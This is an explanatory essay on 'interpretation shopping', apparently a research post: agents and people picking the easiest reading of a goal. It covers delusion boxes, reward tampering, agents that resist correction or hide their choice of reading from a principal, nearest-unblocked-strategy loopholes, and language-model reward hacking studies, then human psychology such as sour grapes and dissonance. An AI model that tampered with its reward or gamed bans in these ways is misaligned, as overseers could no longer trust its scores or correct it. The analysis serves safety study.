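An agent that expects 0.5 without the box will use it by the time it is 67 per cent sure the box exists, and one that expects 0.9 will use it by the time it is 91 per cent sure. Either agent might start sooner. As long as r̄ is below 1, enough exploration can make the agent confident enough to use the box.

Ring and Orseau argue that two other kinds of agent would also use the box. A goal-seeking agent values observations that show success, and each step of delay halves their value. If faking these observations took 3 steps and actually reaching the goal took 10, the agent would use the box even if it gave the box only a 1 in 128 chance of working. A prediction-seeking agent, which scores a point for each input it predicts correctly, would program the box to produce predictable inputs.

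The exception is a knowledge-seeking agent, which learns most from inputs it can't predict. It won't use the box constantly, because its own program's output would teach it nothing about the environment. Its goal, too, depends only on its history of actions and inputs, so a goal about inputs is easy to satisfy only if the agent can produce the inputs it needs.

A reinforcement-learning agent may still do harm after it has secured its reward because, unlike an agent with a trivial reading of its goal, it has to protect its future reward. Ring and Orseau argue that if the environment can alter an agent's code, a reinforcement-learning agent with a delusion box may behave exactly like an agent whose only goal is to survive.

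Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, let two small language models set their own reward by grading their own answers. When one of the models summarised news articles, its reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy score stayed near 0.05, compared with 0.20 when an outside measure set the reward. The incentive explained only part of this gap. On summaries, self-assigned grades exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 when they determined the reward, and by 0.55 even when they did not affect it. On classifying film reviews, where the right answer is clearer, the gap under self-grading was only about 0.20.

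An agent can tamper with its reward even when doing its job would earn more reward. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) rewarded agents for completing a task in a grid world and for relieving artificial needs, and gave some of them an action that reset the needs to zero. In one task, 71 of 80 training runs succeeded without the reset action and only 2 of 80 succeeded with it. Relieving needs could earn at most 0.75 in total, and in every layout Metoyer checked, some way of completing the task earned more. The agents with the reset action had mostly failed to learn, and their choices stayed close to random. Tampering alone is therefore weak evidence that an agent has settled on an easier goal.

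### Goals about the learned model

Hibbard designed his model-based utility functions to avoid the delusion box. The agent looks in its learned model for whatever its goal describes, so its score depends on the model and not directly on its inputs.

In his example of a goal about a hidden variable, the environment has three true-or-false variables, s, r and v. The agent has one sensor for s and one for v, and it can overwrite both sensors. At each step, r takes the previous value of s, and v takes the previous value of r. s nearly always becomes true if exactly one of r and v was true, and false otherwise.

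The sensor readings usually repeat in a cycle of seven steps. Two true-or-false variables have only four combinations and couldn't produce such a cycle alone, so the agent infers a third. It scores a point whenever it sets a switch to the value of this hidden variable, which it can do reliably by watching s. If it overwrote its sensors for long, it would lose track of the hidden variable and be right only half the time, so it leaves them alone.

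This protection depends on the agent needing to keep observing. Hibbard points out that in a fully predictable world, an agent with an accurate model would no longer need its sensors, though he doesn't think our universe is like that. In a later note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2013), he adds that the approach requires an accurate model, but that an agent without one would have simpler problems, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer.

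An agent might still shop for an interpretation if its goal's description matches more than one thing in its model, as a variation on Hibbard's second example shows. In the example, the agent scores a point if its switch at one step matches "the environment variable that is observed" at the next. This variable keeps its value for four steps at a time and then takes a new one at random, so the agent can match it 87.5 per cent of the time. Suppose, however, that a looser matching rule also accepted the sensor's output, which is identical to the variable while the sensor works. The agent could then overwrite the sensor with its previous guess and score every time. An agent that chose this easier match would have the delusion box problem again.

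### Rigging as wireheading

Armstrong argues that rigging, in which an agent steers what it will learn about its goal, is a form of wireheading, and that agents that learn their goals are particularly vulnerable to rigging. In his example, a bot controls access to the private parts of an internet forum and earns a reward for admitting users who have the right to enter. It checks this right by asking for a password.

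If the bot can send only a fixed request for the password, it can't affect who knows it. If it can send any message, its best plan is to tell every user the password and then admit them all. The bot was supposed to discover whether users had the right to enter, but it can now give them that right. This also fits Armstrong's definition of wireheading, since the password is a narrow measure of whether someone has permission.

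In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) study value reinforcement learning, in which an agent assumes that its rewards reflect an unknown utility function and uses them to infer that function. They prove that, without further restrictions, such an agent gives every action the same value as an agent that maximises reward, so this approach alone doesn't prevent wireheading.

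Everitt and Hutter illustrate the problem with a chess-playing agent that can either lose or reach a neutral position, which is worth 0. The agent assigns probability 2/3 to losing being worth −1 and 1/3 to it being worth 1. It can also rewire its reward sensor. If it loses on purpose and makes the sensor report 1, it will conclude that losing is good, so it expects a score of 1. Everitt and Hutter describe this as steering the evidence towards a "more easily satisfied utility function".

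Their repair limits which actions the agent may take. For each state s that an action might lead to, the agent makes two predictions about the reward r. B(r | s) is the probability that its sensor will report r, and C(r | s) is the probability, given its present beliefs about the utility function, that r is what the state is really worth. The agent may take the action only if the two probabilities are equal for every r. Losing and rewiring the sensor fails this test, because the agent is certain to see a reward of 1 but believes there is only a 1/3 chance that losing is worth 1.

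For the permitted actions, the expected score of action a becomes

Σ_s B(s | a) Σ_u C(u) u(s),

where C(u) is the agent's present probability that u is the right utility function. This is the same rule as giving fixed weights to several readings of a goal. Losing now scores −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral position.

The repair is less reliable if the possible utility functions include "whatever the reward sensor reports". Everitt and Hutter point out that such a function is consistent with any reward the agent sees, even after tampering. Rewards from a working sensor can't count against it either, because it then gives the same values as the true function. So designers would have to give it a low probability from the start. If the agent were certain of it, the two predictions would always agree and the restriction would forbid nothing.

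### Judging plans by the present reward function

Another fix is for the agent to judge its plans by its current reward function, as the realistic agents described earlier do. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) illustrate this with an agent that should collect diamonds but starts with a reward function that favours rocks. A user will correct the function if the agent visits them, and the agent can also change it directly.

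An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent changes its reward function to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects both. A realistic agent resists correction, so it avoids the user and collects rocks. A third agent judges plans by its current reward function and assumes that this function will always guide it. It therefore has no reason to avoid the user, and it collects diamonds once the user has corrected the function.

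These results assume that the reward function depends only on the state of the world and affects the world only through the agent's actions. They also assume that the current reward function can score the states the agent predicts, which fails when the agent changes its world model.

Everitt and colleagues describe a problem with reward functions that, like Hibbard's, depend on the agent's beliefs. One predictive model might represent 90 per cent confidence in state 1 over state 2 as (0.9, 0.1), while its replacement represents the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function designed for the first model would then encourage the opposite behaviour, although nothing outside the agent had changed.

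An agent that foresees this may try to keep its predictive model from changing. Hibbard identifies a similar conflict in his own approach. The agent calculates its utility function from the model, so each improvement to the model changes the function. An agent that maximises its current utility function might therefore remove model updates from its design.

Everitt and colleagues note that the agent could instead update its reward function to match the new model. But this update is a translation of the goal, and the agent may still have several translations to choose from. An agent that plans as though its present model will last will neither resist the change nor prepare a good translation.

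Value reinforcement learning has a similar gap. Its candidate utility functions are defined over states in the agent's model, so designers would have to translate every function if the model changed. One way to set the agent's initial beliefs also relies on designers identifying a few states in which the sensors are certain to be accurate, and they would have to find those states again in the new model. Everitt and Hutter list ontology identification among the problems they leave open.

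### Whether a percept reading fits

Reading a goal as being about the agent's own percepts is admissible or not depending on how well that reading fits. De Blanc's measure of fit covers both what the sensors will show and how hidden states will change. A reading based on percepts is sure to preserve the sensor predictions, but may lose the changes in hidden states.

A smaller version of the room example lets us calculate the fit. Each hour, the agent runs the heater, shines the lamp on the thermometer, or does nothing. The room is cold unless the heater is on. The agent's new model has three states.

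| State in the new model | Action that leads to it | What the thermometer shows |
|---|---|---|
| Warm room | Heater | 20 |
| Cold room | Nothing | Low |
| Cold room, warm thermometer | Lamp | 20 |

Suppose the old model had the same three states under different names. Mapping each state to its counterpart then gives a penalty of zero. A percept reading would map the lamp state to "warm room", since the thermometer shows 20 in both. This mapping would predict every sensor reading correctly, but nothing in the new model would correspond to the old state of a cold room with a warm thermometer. The old model predicts that the lamp leads to that state, so the penalty is infinite and the percept reading is not admissible.

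Now suppose the old model had only two states, a warm room in which the thermometer shows 20 and a cold room in which it shows a low reading. The agent had seen the lamp bring the reading up to 20, so it believed the lamp warmed the room. When it adopts the new model, if it maps the lamp state to "cold room", the old model predicts a low reading where the agent sees 20, and the penalty is infinite. If it maps the lamp state to "warm room", the total penalty is 6 ln 2, or about 4.2, the lowest of any mapping.

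In this case, de Blanc's method chooses the percept reading even though the agent isn't shopping for an easy one, and the agent can use the lamp and count the room as warm. The old model was wrong about the lamp, and de Blanc's measure scores a mapping higher for preserving the old model's mistakes as well as its correct predictions. A percept reading can therefore be admissible, or even the best fit, if the old model didn't distinguish the room from the thermometer.

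An agent that judged interpretations of its goal only by how well they fit its past experience could face a tie, even if its old model did make that distinction. If nobody had ever shone a lamp on the thermometer or edited the record, the interpretations based on the room, the thermometer and the record would all fit equally well, and an agent looking for the easiest one could choose the record. Showing the agent a few hours in which the thermometer was wrong would be enough to separate the room interpretation from the other two.

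## Forbidding bad readings one at a time

A principal who caught an agent writing "20" in its temperature record could tell it that the goal isn't about the record. But if the agent chose that reading because it was easy to satisfy, it will now look for the easiest reading still allowed, which may not be the one the principal meant.

Yudkowsky describes the same problem for actions in Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*. An AI has the goal of making people happy, and at first it tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. Once it is capable enough to think of giving people heroin, it plans to do so. Its programmers notice in time and penalise giving humans heroin by 100 points. The AI switches to cocaine and then, once they have penalised the known drugs, to inventing a new one. As they add more penalties, it plans to build a separate machine to give the heroin, then to pay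 humans to do it, then to run an advertising campaign. After the last penalty it goes back to helping with the garbage, and all seems well until it is too capable for anyone to edit. It then notices that it could alter people's brains so that they make their own opiates.

In each round, the programmers replace the utility function Uᵢ with Uᵢ + Pᵢ, where Pᵢ penalises the behaviour they just saw. The AI planned that behaviour because it scored best, and very similar behaviour probably scores almost as well. Its new plan is therefore likely to be the old one with the smallest change that avoids the penalty. Yudkowsky calls this the nearest unblocked strategy.

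He expects this under three conditions:

1. The AI searches for whatever meets some criterion, such as having certain consequences, so blocking one result leaves it free to find another.
2. The domain is rich. *rich domain*, a short definition of the term, requires a search space too large and irregular for people to find all the best strategies, and no known rules that would let them exclude surprises.
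3. The AI has no exact specification of what people value in that domain.

Tic-tac-toe is too simple to be a rich domain. If a player must avoid the centre square, anyone can check that no other square plays the same way. Abstract chess is far more complicated, but a chess program can identify exactly which final positions are wins, so nobody has to keep correcting its definition of winning. A real game against a person has many more options, and Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* lists bribing or drugging the opponent and moving the pieces while they aren't looking.

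Patches fail again when the agent gains new options, because each patch covers only what the programmers had thought of. "Poisonous" is a single word, but the set of molecules it covers has a very complicated boundary. "Make people happy, but not in worthless ways" sounds simple to people who already know what they consider worthless. An AI that fully shared their concept of worthlessness would need no list of exceptions, but a few labelled examples are unlikely to convey it. *patch resistant* adds that a specification can be wrong in many independent ways, so correcting one error may not correct the others.

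### Three bans on an easy reading

Suppose the agent must again keep a room at 20 degrees, and it judges readings of this goal only by how well they fit past experience. In the past, the whole room had one temperature and nobody interfered with the thermometer, so all the readings below fit equally well. The principal means the whole room, which the agent can keep at 20 degrees for 80 per cent of hours.

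| Latest ban | Easiest reading left | What the agent does | Share of hours satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The record says 20 | Writes "20" | 1.00 |
| Not the record | The thermometer shows 20 | Shines a lamp on it | 0.95 |
| Not the thermometer's display | The air touching the thermometer is at 20 | Heats a small box around it | 0.93 |
| Not air in a box | The air within a metre of the thermometer is at 20 | Curtains off a corner and heats it | 0.90 |

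After three bans, most of the room is still cold. Banning "within a metre" would still allow "within 1.1 metres". The principal could instead ban every reading that covers less than the whole room, but the agent might then take the goal to be about the average temperature over a day, and overheat the room whenever that is easiest.

If each ban removes one reading, the principal needs as many bans as there are admissible readings easier than the intended one. In a toy example with ten coins under lids, 1,024 maps fit perfectly, and each implies that a certain number of coins need flipping. If the right map requires five flips, 386 maps are easier (1 + 10 + 45 + 120 + 210), and the principal would have to ban all of them. Ten records of which pole is heads would be enough instead.

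### When the candidates are maps between models

An interpretation shopper by definition searches for an easy reading, so it meets Yudkowsky's first condition. De Blanc's method instead searches for the map that fits best. If someone banned that map, the method would return the one with the next best fit, however hard that made the goal to satisfy.

The models determine whether the set of maps is rich. In de Blanc's corridor, there are 4⁵, or 1,024, ways to match each of the five new places with one of the four old ones. Eight of these fit the observations, and they differ only in how they match the middle places. All eight give the new places the same utilities, so an agent restricted to them could gain nothing by shopping, and a person could check this by hand.

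De Blanc also allows maps that spread a new state over several old ones, and there are infinitely many of those. Banning a map that assigns a probability of 0.503 to one old state leaves another that assigns 0.504. Even if each new state must map to a single old one, a model with 1,000 states can be mapped to one with 100 in 10²⁰⁰⁰ ways. Nobody could check them individually, though a general argument about fit might exclude most of them.

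The remaining condition is that the agent has no exact specification of what people value. This usually holds when readings tie, because if the agent had access to something that identified the intended reading, the principal could point to it instead of banning bad readings.

Old bans can also weaken when the agent changes its model, because the bans have to be translated into the new one. Suppose the agent learns that its "record" is a pattern of charge in one memory chip, with a copy in another. The ban on the record may or may not cover the copy, and an agent that shops for interpretations would choose whichever reading of the ban excluded least.

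The closest research problem to this is eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), or getting an AI to report what it knows. *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a contest announcement, considers a case where an AI and a human each model the same reality as a network of variables linked by probabilities. Designers want a "direct translation" from the AI's network to the human's. If they search for any mapping between the two, they may get a "human simulator", which translates the observations correctly but fills in everything else as a human looking at the same data would, and so repeats the human's mistakes.

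One suggestion was to penalise a reporter (the part of the system that answers questions) if it also worked with many different predictive models, as a human simulator would. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives the counterexample of a reporter that checks whether it has the expected model and behaves inconsistently if not. Two contestants proposed also penalising reporters that could easily be converted into one that worked with many models. The organisers replied that training could produce a disguised version of the bad reporter. These are thought experiments, and training selects the bad reporter because it performs well, not because it makes a goal easier. But the penalties fail in the same way as bans on readings.

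### Would anyone build an agent like this?

In a comment on Yudkowsky's text, the AI researcher Paul Christiano wrote that nobody was likely to build a system that maximises something while excluding a list of bad solutions, because the design looks "totally doomed". He argued that if people can't explicitly define what they want, they need a system that doesn't maximise an explicit definition. He thought reasonable researchers would work on other designs, and that this was probably what some who dismissed the problem meant.

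Yudkowsky suspected that his underlying disagreement with Christiano was about whether advanced agents would search a rich space for the highest-scoring option. Christiano favoured agents that act in ways an overseer would approve of, but Yudkowsky bet that these agents, once specified in more detail, would also turn out to search this way. For interpretation shopping, Christiano's reply suggests removing the search for an easy reading instead of trying to restrict it.

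Researchers have since built something close to what Christiano doubted, but with a learned score instead of an explicit goal. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a language model to write counselling replies that a second model, fitted to psychologists' preferences, would score highly. Every five training steps, a third model looked for bad habits that the scoring seemed to encourage and could add one penalty. Each reply lost half a point for every active penalty it triggered.

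The penalties helped. Late in training, the model averaged 3.84 on a separate test scored from 1 to 6, compared with 3.39 for a model trained without them. But five of the 20 penalties were for versions of one habit, giving explanations nobody had asked for, and were added at steps 25, 57, 102, 162 and 177. This looks like a series of nearest unblocked strategies, although the third model may have described one persistent habit five times, despite a check for duplicates. When Baldo and colleagues retrained the scoring model to correct the habits they had found, the model in the next run exploited it in mostly different ways.

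Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, trained models in 72 simulated systems of rules and banned each successful exploit before the next round. In longer runs of 100 rounds, the best scores mostly came early, but the models kept finding loopholes. Some later plans reused the mechanism of a banned exploit while complying with the wording of the ban. The training gave extra reward to any permitted plan that beat the previous best, so it encouraged the search for loopholes more than ordinary use would.

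Yudkowsky recommends limiting an AI to categories of strategies and "goal instantiations" that people have approved, instead of allowing everything they haven't banned. An agent that shops for interpretations would still choose the easiest approved reading, but the principal would have accepted any of them. *Designing an AI Agent That Does Not Tutor* (2026) gives a small example from a physics-teaching agent, which praised students more after its designers listed phrases of praise it must not use. They replaced the list with a few permitted openings and one principle, that replies to right and wrong answers should be indistinguishable, and found no praise in 16 test replies. The list seems to have failed because it showed the model what praise sounded like, not because the model was looking for a way around it.

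### Learning from the pattern of bans

Armstrong proposed in *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* that an agent should treat bans as examples to generalize from. If its owner forbids a cleaning robot from breaking white vases, then blue ones, then red ones, the robot should infer that it shouldn't break any vases. He hoped that a varied enough set of bans, including bans on vacuuming the cat and using bleach on paintings, might even teach a robot not to imprison small children. In the room example, the agent would need to infer from bans on the record, the display and the box that the goal concerns the whole room.

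One commenter was hopeful because neural networks tend to learn simple rules before complicated ones, and "don't break vases" is simpler than a list of colours. Another replied that this helps only when the simple rule is the one people want. If people reward an agent by pressing a button, the simplest explanation of its rewards may be that they come from the button. Armstrong had raised a similar worry, that the agent might learn to manipulate people. The bans in the room example also fit the rule "avoid whatever the principal has noticed", and an agent that learned this rule would hide its choice of reading.

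A third commenter found the vase example unrealistic, arguing that a child scolded by his grandfather for breaking a white vase doesn't conclude that he may break other things. Armstrong answered that the patches only illustrated the point. He later wrote that he no longer really agreed with the post, but didn't say which parts he rejected.

### Telling the agent how unsure the goal is

Armstrong (2019), in *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem*, proposed that designers give the agent two things in addition to a list of bans: W, their best attempt at a goal, and Δ, a description of how far W might be from what they want. The agent then treats a ban as evidence about what people tend to care about and forget to mention.

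In Armstrong's example, a robot loses one point for each turn it takes to reach a flag and 100 points if it runs over a baby. It avoids the baby and crushes some vases. Armstrong then has the robot assume that one unfamiliar object in six matters, with a 10-point penalty for crushing one that does. Crushing an object now loses the robot about 1.7 points on average, so it does this only to save at least two turns. Its best route takes nine turns and crosses two objects, for an expected score of −9 − 10 × 2/6, or about −12.3.

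The designers may also underestimate how much they have left out. Suppose they first say that one object in twelve matters, then one in nine, then one in six, when in hindsight they would say one in three. A robot that noticed the pattern could assume one in three immediately and would then risk crushing only one object.

Applied to readings, this proposal resembles giving each one a fixed weight. Suppose the four easy readings of the room goal and the intended one have equal weights. Heating the whole room satisfies all five in 80 per cent of hours, so it scores 0.80. If heating the corner satisfies the four easy readings in 90 per cent of hours and the intended one in 10 per cent, it scores 0.74. The agent therefore heats the whole room, even though no reading has been banned. But if someone lists eight easy readings and gives all nine equal weight, heating the corner scores 0.81, and the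 agent does that instead.

The researcher Abram Demski made a more general version of this objection in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*. A weighted mixture of slightly wrong goals is itself a slightly wrong goal, so it's unclear why maximising it would be safe. The weights set the rate at which the agent trades one goal against another, but they don't reserve a share of resources for each goal. With a weight below one half, the true goal could end up with nothing if some outcome satisfied all the others. For example, an agent that values paperclips and staples equally has no reason to make some of each. It will make whichever takes less material, unless it can find an object that counts as both and takes less than twice as much.

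Armstrong replied that the true goal would lose less if its value fell steeply whenever something important was missing, because the agent would then avoid driving it to zero. Demski agreed that some extra assumption was needed but was less sure it should be about resources. He also pointed out that the usual guarantees require the true goal to be among the candidates. *AISC team report*, which builds on Demski's post, concludes that an ideal set of beliefs about the goal would avoid Goodhart effects as far as the agent's knowledge allowed. It adds that specifying and updating such beliefs is intractable in practice.

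### What more facts would not settle

Wei Dai asked how the agent would discover a mistake about which its designers had expressed no doubt, such as wrongly giving some kind of computation a value of zero. Armstrong admitted that this part of the proposal was underdeveloped. Dai also cited the researcher Jessica Taylor, who had earlier examined several ways for an AI to represent people's uncertainty about their own goals and found that none made the AI reliably open to correction.

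Armstrong answered that "uncertainty" was perhaps the wrong word. He meant that a concept's boundary can be fuzzy, and would stay so even to someone who knew everything about the universe, logic and human brains. An AI that learns to tell cats from dogs has to draw a boundary that nobody gave it, and he expected that an AI learning to tell acceptable worlds from unacceptable ones would have to do the same. Whether carbon-14 counts towards diamond is a question of this kind.

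The difference affects what an agent should do. In the coin example, an agent that is uncertain which pole is heads gains by finding out. If no fact connects either pole with heads, and the agent permanently gives each mapping half the credit, it has nothing to find out. An agent that mistook this second case for uncertainty might keep searching for an answer that doesn't exist, or accept the first remark that seemed to supply one. An agent that made the opposite mistake would settle for a compromise when it could have asked which pole is heads.

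Dai objected that a permanently fuzzy goal could be extremely wasteful, because the agent would keep using resources on things people might have valued but don't. The agent might also obstruct people's attempts to clarify their values, since once they had done so, they would want to change its goal or shut it down. Dai argued that if the plan relied on being able to shut the agent down, people's safety would depend mostly on that ability.

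Armstrong accepted that some fuzziness would always remain. He was also working on ways to construct people's actual values, and saw the fuzzy goal as a fallback if that work stalled with some ambiguity left. He thought the loss acceptable if maximising a single sharp goal would probably end badly, especially since he believed extra resources matter less to people the more they already have.

Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, described a "nearest unblocked model" problem that arises earlier, when the AI chooses how to model people. He argued that giving the AI more models to choose from doesn't help, because the one that predicts best may describe a person as a collection of microscopic parts, with no intentions or values for the AI to serve. He proposed scoring models on other qualities as well as prediction, but acknowledged that nobody had yet defined those qualities.

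## How people reinterpret goals and standards to suit themselves

People also state goals in words that allow several readings, and they often have a reason to prefer one of them. Suppose a woman resolves to become fluent in Spanish, but after a year of lessons she can barely follow a conversation. She might decide that Spanish isn't worth learning. She might keep the goal but decide that her teacher was useless, which makes the failure easier to bear. Or she might decide that "fluent" means able to order dinner, which she can already do.

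Any of these would make her feel better, but only redefining "fluent" is interpretation shopping in the strict sense. If she decides that Spanish isn't worth learning, she values the goal less but still knows she hasn't achieved it. If she blames her teacher, she changes a belief about the world but keeps the same goal. Much of the best-known research in psychology is about devalued goals and convenient beliefs, so it is only indirectly relevant to interpretation shopping.

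### Sour grapes

In the fable, a hungry fox can't reach some grapes and walks away saying they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster uses the story to describe "adaptive preference formation", in which people adjust what they want to what they can get. Elster's chapter *Sour grapes* (2016), from a book first published in 1983, presents this as a problem for utilitarians who judge policies by how well they satisfy people's wants. By that standard, keeping the fox away from the grapes does him no harm, because he thinks they are sour. But he thinks so only because he already believed he couldn't have them, so his preference is a poor justification for keeping him away.

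Similarly, when an agent chooses the reading of its goal that is easiest to satisfy, a high score is poor evidence that it has served its principal.

Elster distinguishes sour grapes from deliberate character planning. A Stoic or a Buddhist may also end up wanting only what is available, but does so because they want their desires to fit the world and knowingly work towards that. The fox in the fable has no such plan. What Elster calls a drive changes the fox's desires without his awareness, and he would not say that he dislikes the grapes because they are out of reach. Interpretation shopping can also happen on purpose or without the person noticing.

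The fox's words suggest a changed belief as much as a changed desire. He may like sweet grapes as much as ever and merely have persuaded himself that these ones aren't sweet. Elster quotes the economist Serge-Christophe Kolm, who remarks that the fox would be a good Buddhist if he hadn't reached his conclusion through an illusion about the grapes. Whether his belief or his desire changed, the fox doesn't change what counts as getting the grapes. A fox that shopped for interpretations would still want grapes but decide that "grapes" included the blackberries within his reach.

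Hallgeir Sjåstad, Roy Baumeister and Michael Ent ran six experiments with 1,304 people to test whether people belittle a goal after failing at it, as the fox did with the grapes. Pedersen (2020) summarises the experiments in *Greener grass or sour grapes?*. In five of them, participants did a practice round of a cognitive test and received good or poor feedback at random. In the other, the feedback was about their academic performance. The researchers also considered the opposite hypothesis, that failure makes success look more attractive, which Scientific American describes in *Does Failure Make Victory Seem Sweeter?*.

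The results supported the sour-grapes explanation. People who had received poor feedback expected less happiness from a future top score than people who had received good feedback. When the researchers then gave everyone a top score, the two groups were equally happy. The feedback was random, so a difference in ability can't explain the lower expectations.

These participants devalued success but did not redefine it, since what counted as a top score stayed the same. Their later happiness suggests that they still wanted to do well and had only misjudged how much they would enjoy it. Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002), in *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, report a related effect for political outcomes that people weren't responsible for. In two studies, people adjusted how desirable they found a future event to match how likely it seemed. This effect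 also changes how much people value an outcome without changing what the outcome would consist of.

### Cognitive dissonance

Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort of holding thoughts that conflict with each other or with one's behaviour. The psychologist Leon Festinger proposed in 1957 that people are motivated to relieve this discomfort, often by changing an attitude. According to LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, Elster saw sour grapes as an unconscious reaction to the pain of wanting something out of reach. If Festinger is right, people also have a motive for interpretation shopping, since redefining a goal would relieve the discomfort of failing at it.

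A common way to test the theory is to have people write an essay against their own opinion. The theory predicts that the opinions of those who feel free to refuse will move further towards the essay's position, because they can't excuse what they wrote by saying they had to. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 4,898 students in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. In most laboratories, the essay argued for higher tuition fees. The researchers told one group to write the essay, reminded a second group that they could refuse, and asked a third, who could also refuse, to write about other policies instead. All the ratings below are on a scale from 1 to 9.

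| Group | How free they felt to refuse | Support for the policy afterwards | Average change from an earlier rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for the policy, reminded they could refuse | 6.50 | 2.60 | +1.00 |
| Argued for the policy, told to write | 4.44 | 2.66 | +0.97 |
| Wrote about other policies, reminded they could refuse | 6.91 | 2.14 | +0.47 |

The reminder made students feel freer but had no detectable effect on their attitudes. Arguing for the policy had a small effect, making students more favourable to it by about a quarter of a standard deviation compared with writing about other policies. Students who wrote about other policies also became somewhat more favourable, so the essay accounts for only about half of the shift among those who argued for the policy. The 1983 experiment that Vaidis and colleagues used as their model had ten people in each group and reported an effect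 of 2.4 standard deviations.

Students who wrote essays arguing for the policy reported more discomfort and inner conflict than the others, as the theory predicts. But among those reminded that they could refuse, the most uncomfortable students supported the policy least afterwards. Vaidis and colleagues acknowledge that the essay writers may simply have persuaded themselves by thinking of arguments.

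Critics objected that the students who were told to write still felt fairly free, so they may have experienced dissonance too. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, reply that the comparison groups in nine earlier studies felt even freer, yet researchers still took those results as support for the theory. They agree that their own result doesn't disprove the theory. But most of the earlier experiments they list had fewer than 25 people per group, so the older evidence is weaker than its quantity suggests.

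Even a successful replication would not have been evidence of interpretation shopping, because the students changed how they felt about a fee increase without changing what they meant by the term.

### Valuing what one has chosen

Dissonance researchers have also studied whether choosing something makes people like it more. If it does, someone who adopted an easy reading for convenience might later sincerely believe it was the best one. In the usual experiment, which dates back to Jack Brehm in 1956, people rate several items, choose between two they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. The chosen item's rating tends to rise and the rejected item's tends to fall.

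Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, argued that the gap between someone's ratings of two items can grow after she chooses between them, even if her preferences don't change. Suppose her true liking for two posters is 6 and 4, and each rating she gives is randomly one point too high or too low. Sometimes she will rate both posters 5, and the experimenter will ask her to choose between them. She picks the one she likes more. When she rates them again, her ratings average 6 for the chosen poster and 4 for the rejected one. The gap has grown by two points on average because the first ratings were inaccurate, and her choice revealed which poster she already preferred.

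One remedy is to have a second group rate everything twice before choosing. Their ratings contain the same statistical effect, but their choice can't have caused it, so researchers can subtract it from the first group's result.

In *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, Alós-Ferrer and Shi showed that Chen and Risen's general mathematical proof was incorrect, although the result holds under narrower conditions. Chen and Risen's practical criticism still led to better experiments. In *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) combined the results of studies designed to avoid the problem and concluded that choosing does change preferences.

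This part of dissonance research has therefore held up better than the essay experiments. Its findings make it plausible that people grow attached to a reading of a goal once they have picked it. But the experiments concern preferences between items and don't show that people pick readings because they are easy to satisfy.

### A prophecy that failed

The most famous story in dissonance research comes closer to reinterpretation. Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, predicted that a great flood would strike on December 21, 1954, and that flying saucers would rescue her followers first. Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter joined the group under false pretences and described it in *When Prophecy Fails* (1956). When no saucers came, Martin announced a new message that the flood had been called off because the group had spread so much light. According to the book, the believers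 kept their faith and began seeking converts, which they had made little effort to do before.

*Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (Kelly, 2025) uses newly opened archives to argue that this account is largely false. The group had been recruiting for months before the prophecy failed. Its members had written to magazines, planned a book and pressed their beliefs on visiting teenagers. The group broke up soon after the failure.

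The researchers also influenced the events they studied. Riecken had let the group believe that he had special spiritual standing. When Martin offered a first explanation for the missing saucers, Riecken mocked it and left the house. He came back and said his doubts were gone, and Martin then began writing the message about the cancelled flood. Because of this influence, the case is poor evidence of what believers do when left alone.

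Kelly's sources do include one clear reinterpretation. Martin told a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected a spaceman to pick her up physically, and her follower Charles Laughead suggested that "maybe it was our spirits that were lifted." Laughead changed what being picked up meant so that the prophecy could count as fulfilled, whereas the message about the cancelled flood had kept the prophecy's meaning and given a reason why it didn't come true. His reading is nearly trivial, because it is hard to say what would have shown it to be false.

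Kelly treats these remarks as a retreat from the prophecy. The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off* describes Martin's position as more nuanced than a simple admission of error, and quotes the historian Aaron Gulyas, who thinks Kelly should have paid more attention to how the group's leaders became more committed to UFOs in general. Gulyas also doubts that the book's flaws weaken the idea of cognitive dissonance much. But the spiritual reading doesn't seem to have lasted, since Kelly found no defence of the prophecy in 24 volumes of Martin's later teachings. A tentative remark to a magazine shows that people can produce a convenient reading after a failure, but not that they then live by it.

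### Defining a trait by one's own strengths

Research on how people rate themselves provides better evidence that they adopt convenient standards. Dunning, Leuenberger and Sherman (1995) cite a survey in which 94 per cent of college professors said their work was above average. They argue that self-serving definitions of success are crucial to such results. Behavioral Scientist's *How to Remedy “Better-than-Average” Effects* gives the example of a man who thinks good drivers are cautious and his grandson, who thinks good drivers have quick reactions. Each would consider himself the better driver and could be right by his own definition.

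A simple calculation shows how much this can inflate ratings. Suppose that good driving could mean any one of k skills, that being good at one skill says nothing about being good at another, and that every driver knows exactly how he ranks on each. If all the drivers use the same skill as their definition, half of them are above the median. If each driver uses the skill he is best at, the only ones who don't come out above the median are those who fall below it on every skill. The share who can call themselves better than most is then

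1 − (1/2)ᵏ.

The figure is 75 per cent with two skills and about 94 per cent with four. The match with the professors' figure is a coincidence, but the calculation shows that people could produce a figure like theirs without any false beliefs about their own abilities. An interpretation shopper benefits from a vague goal in the same way.

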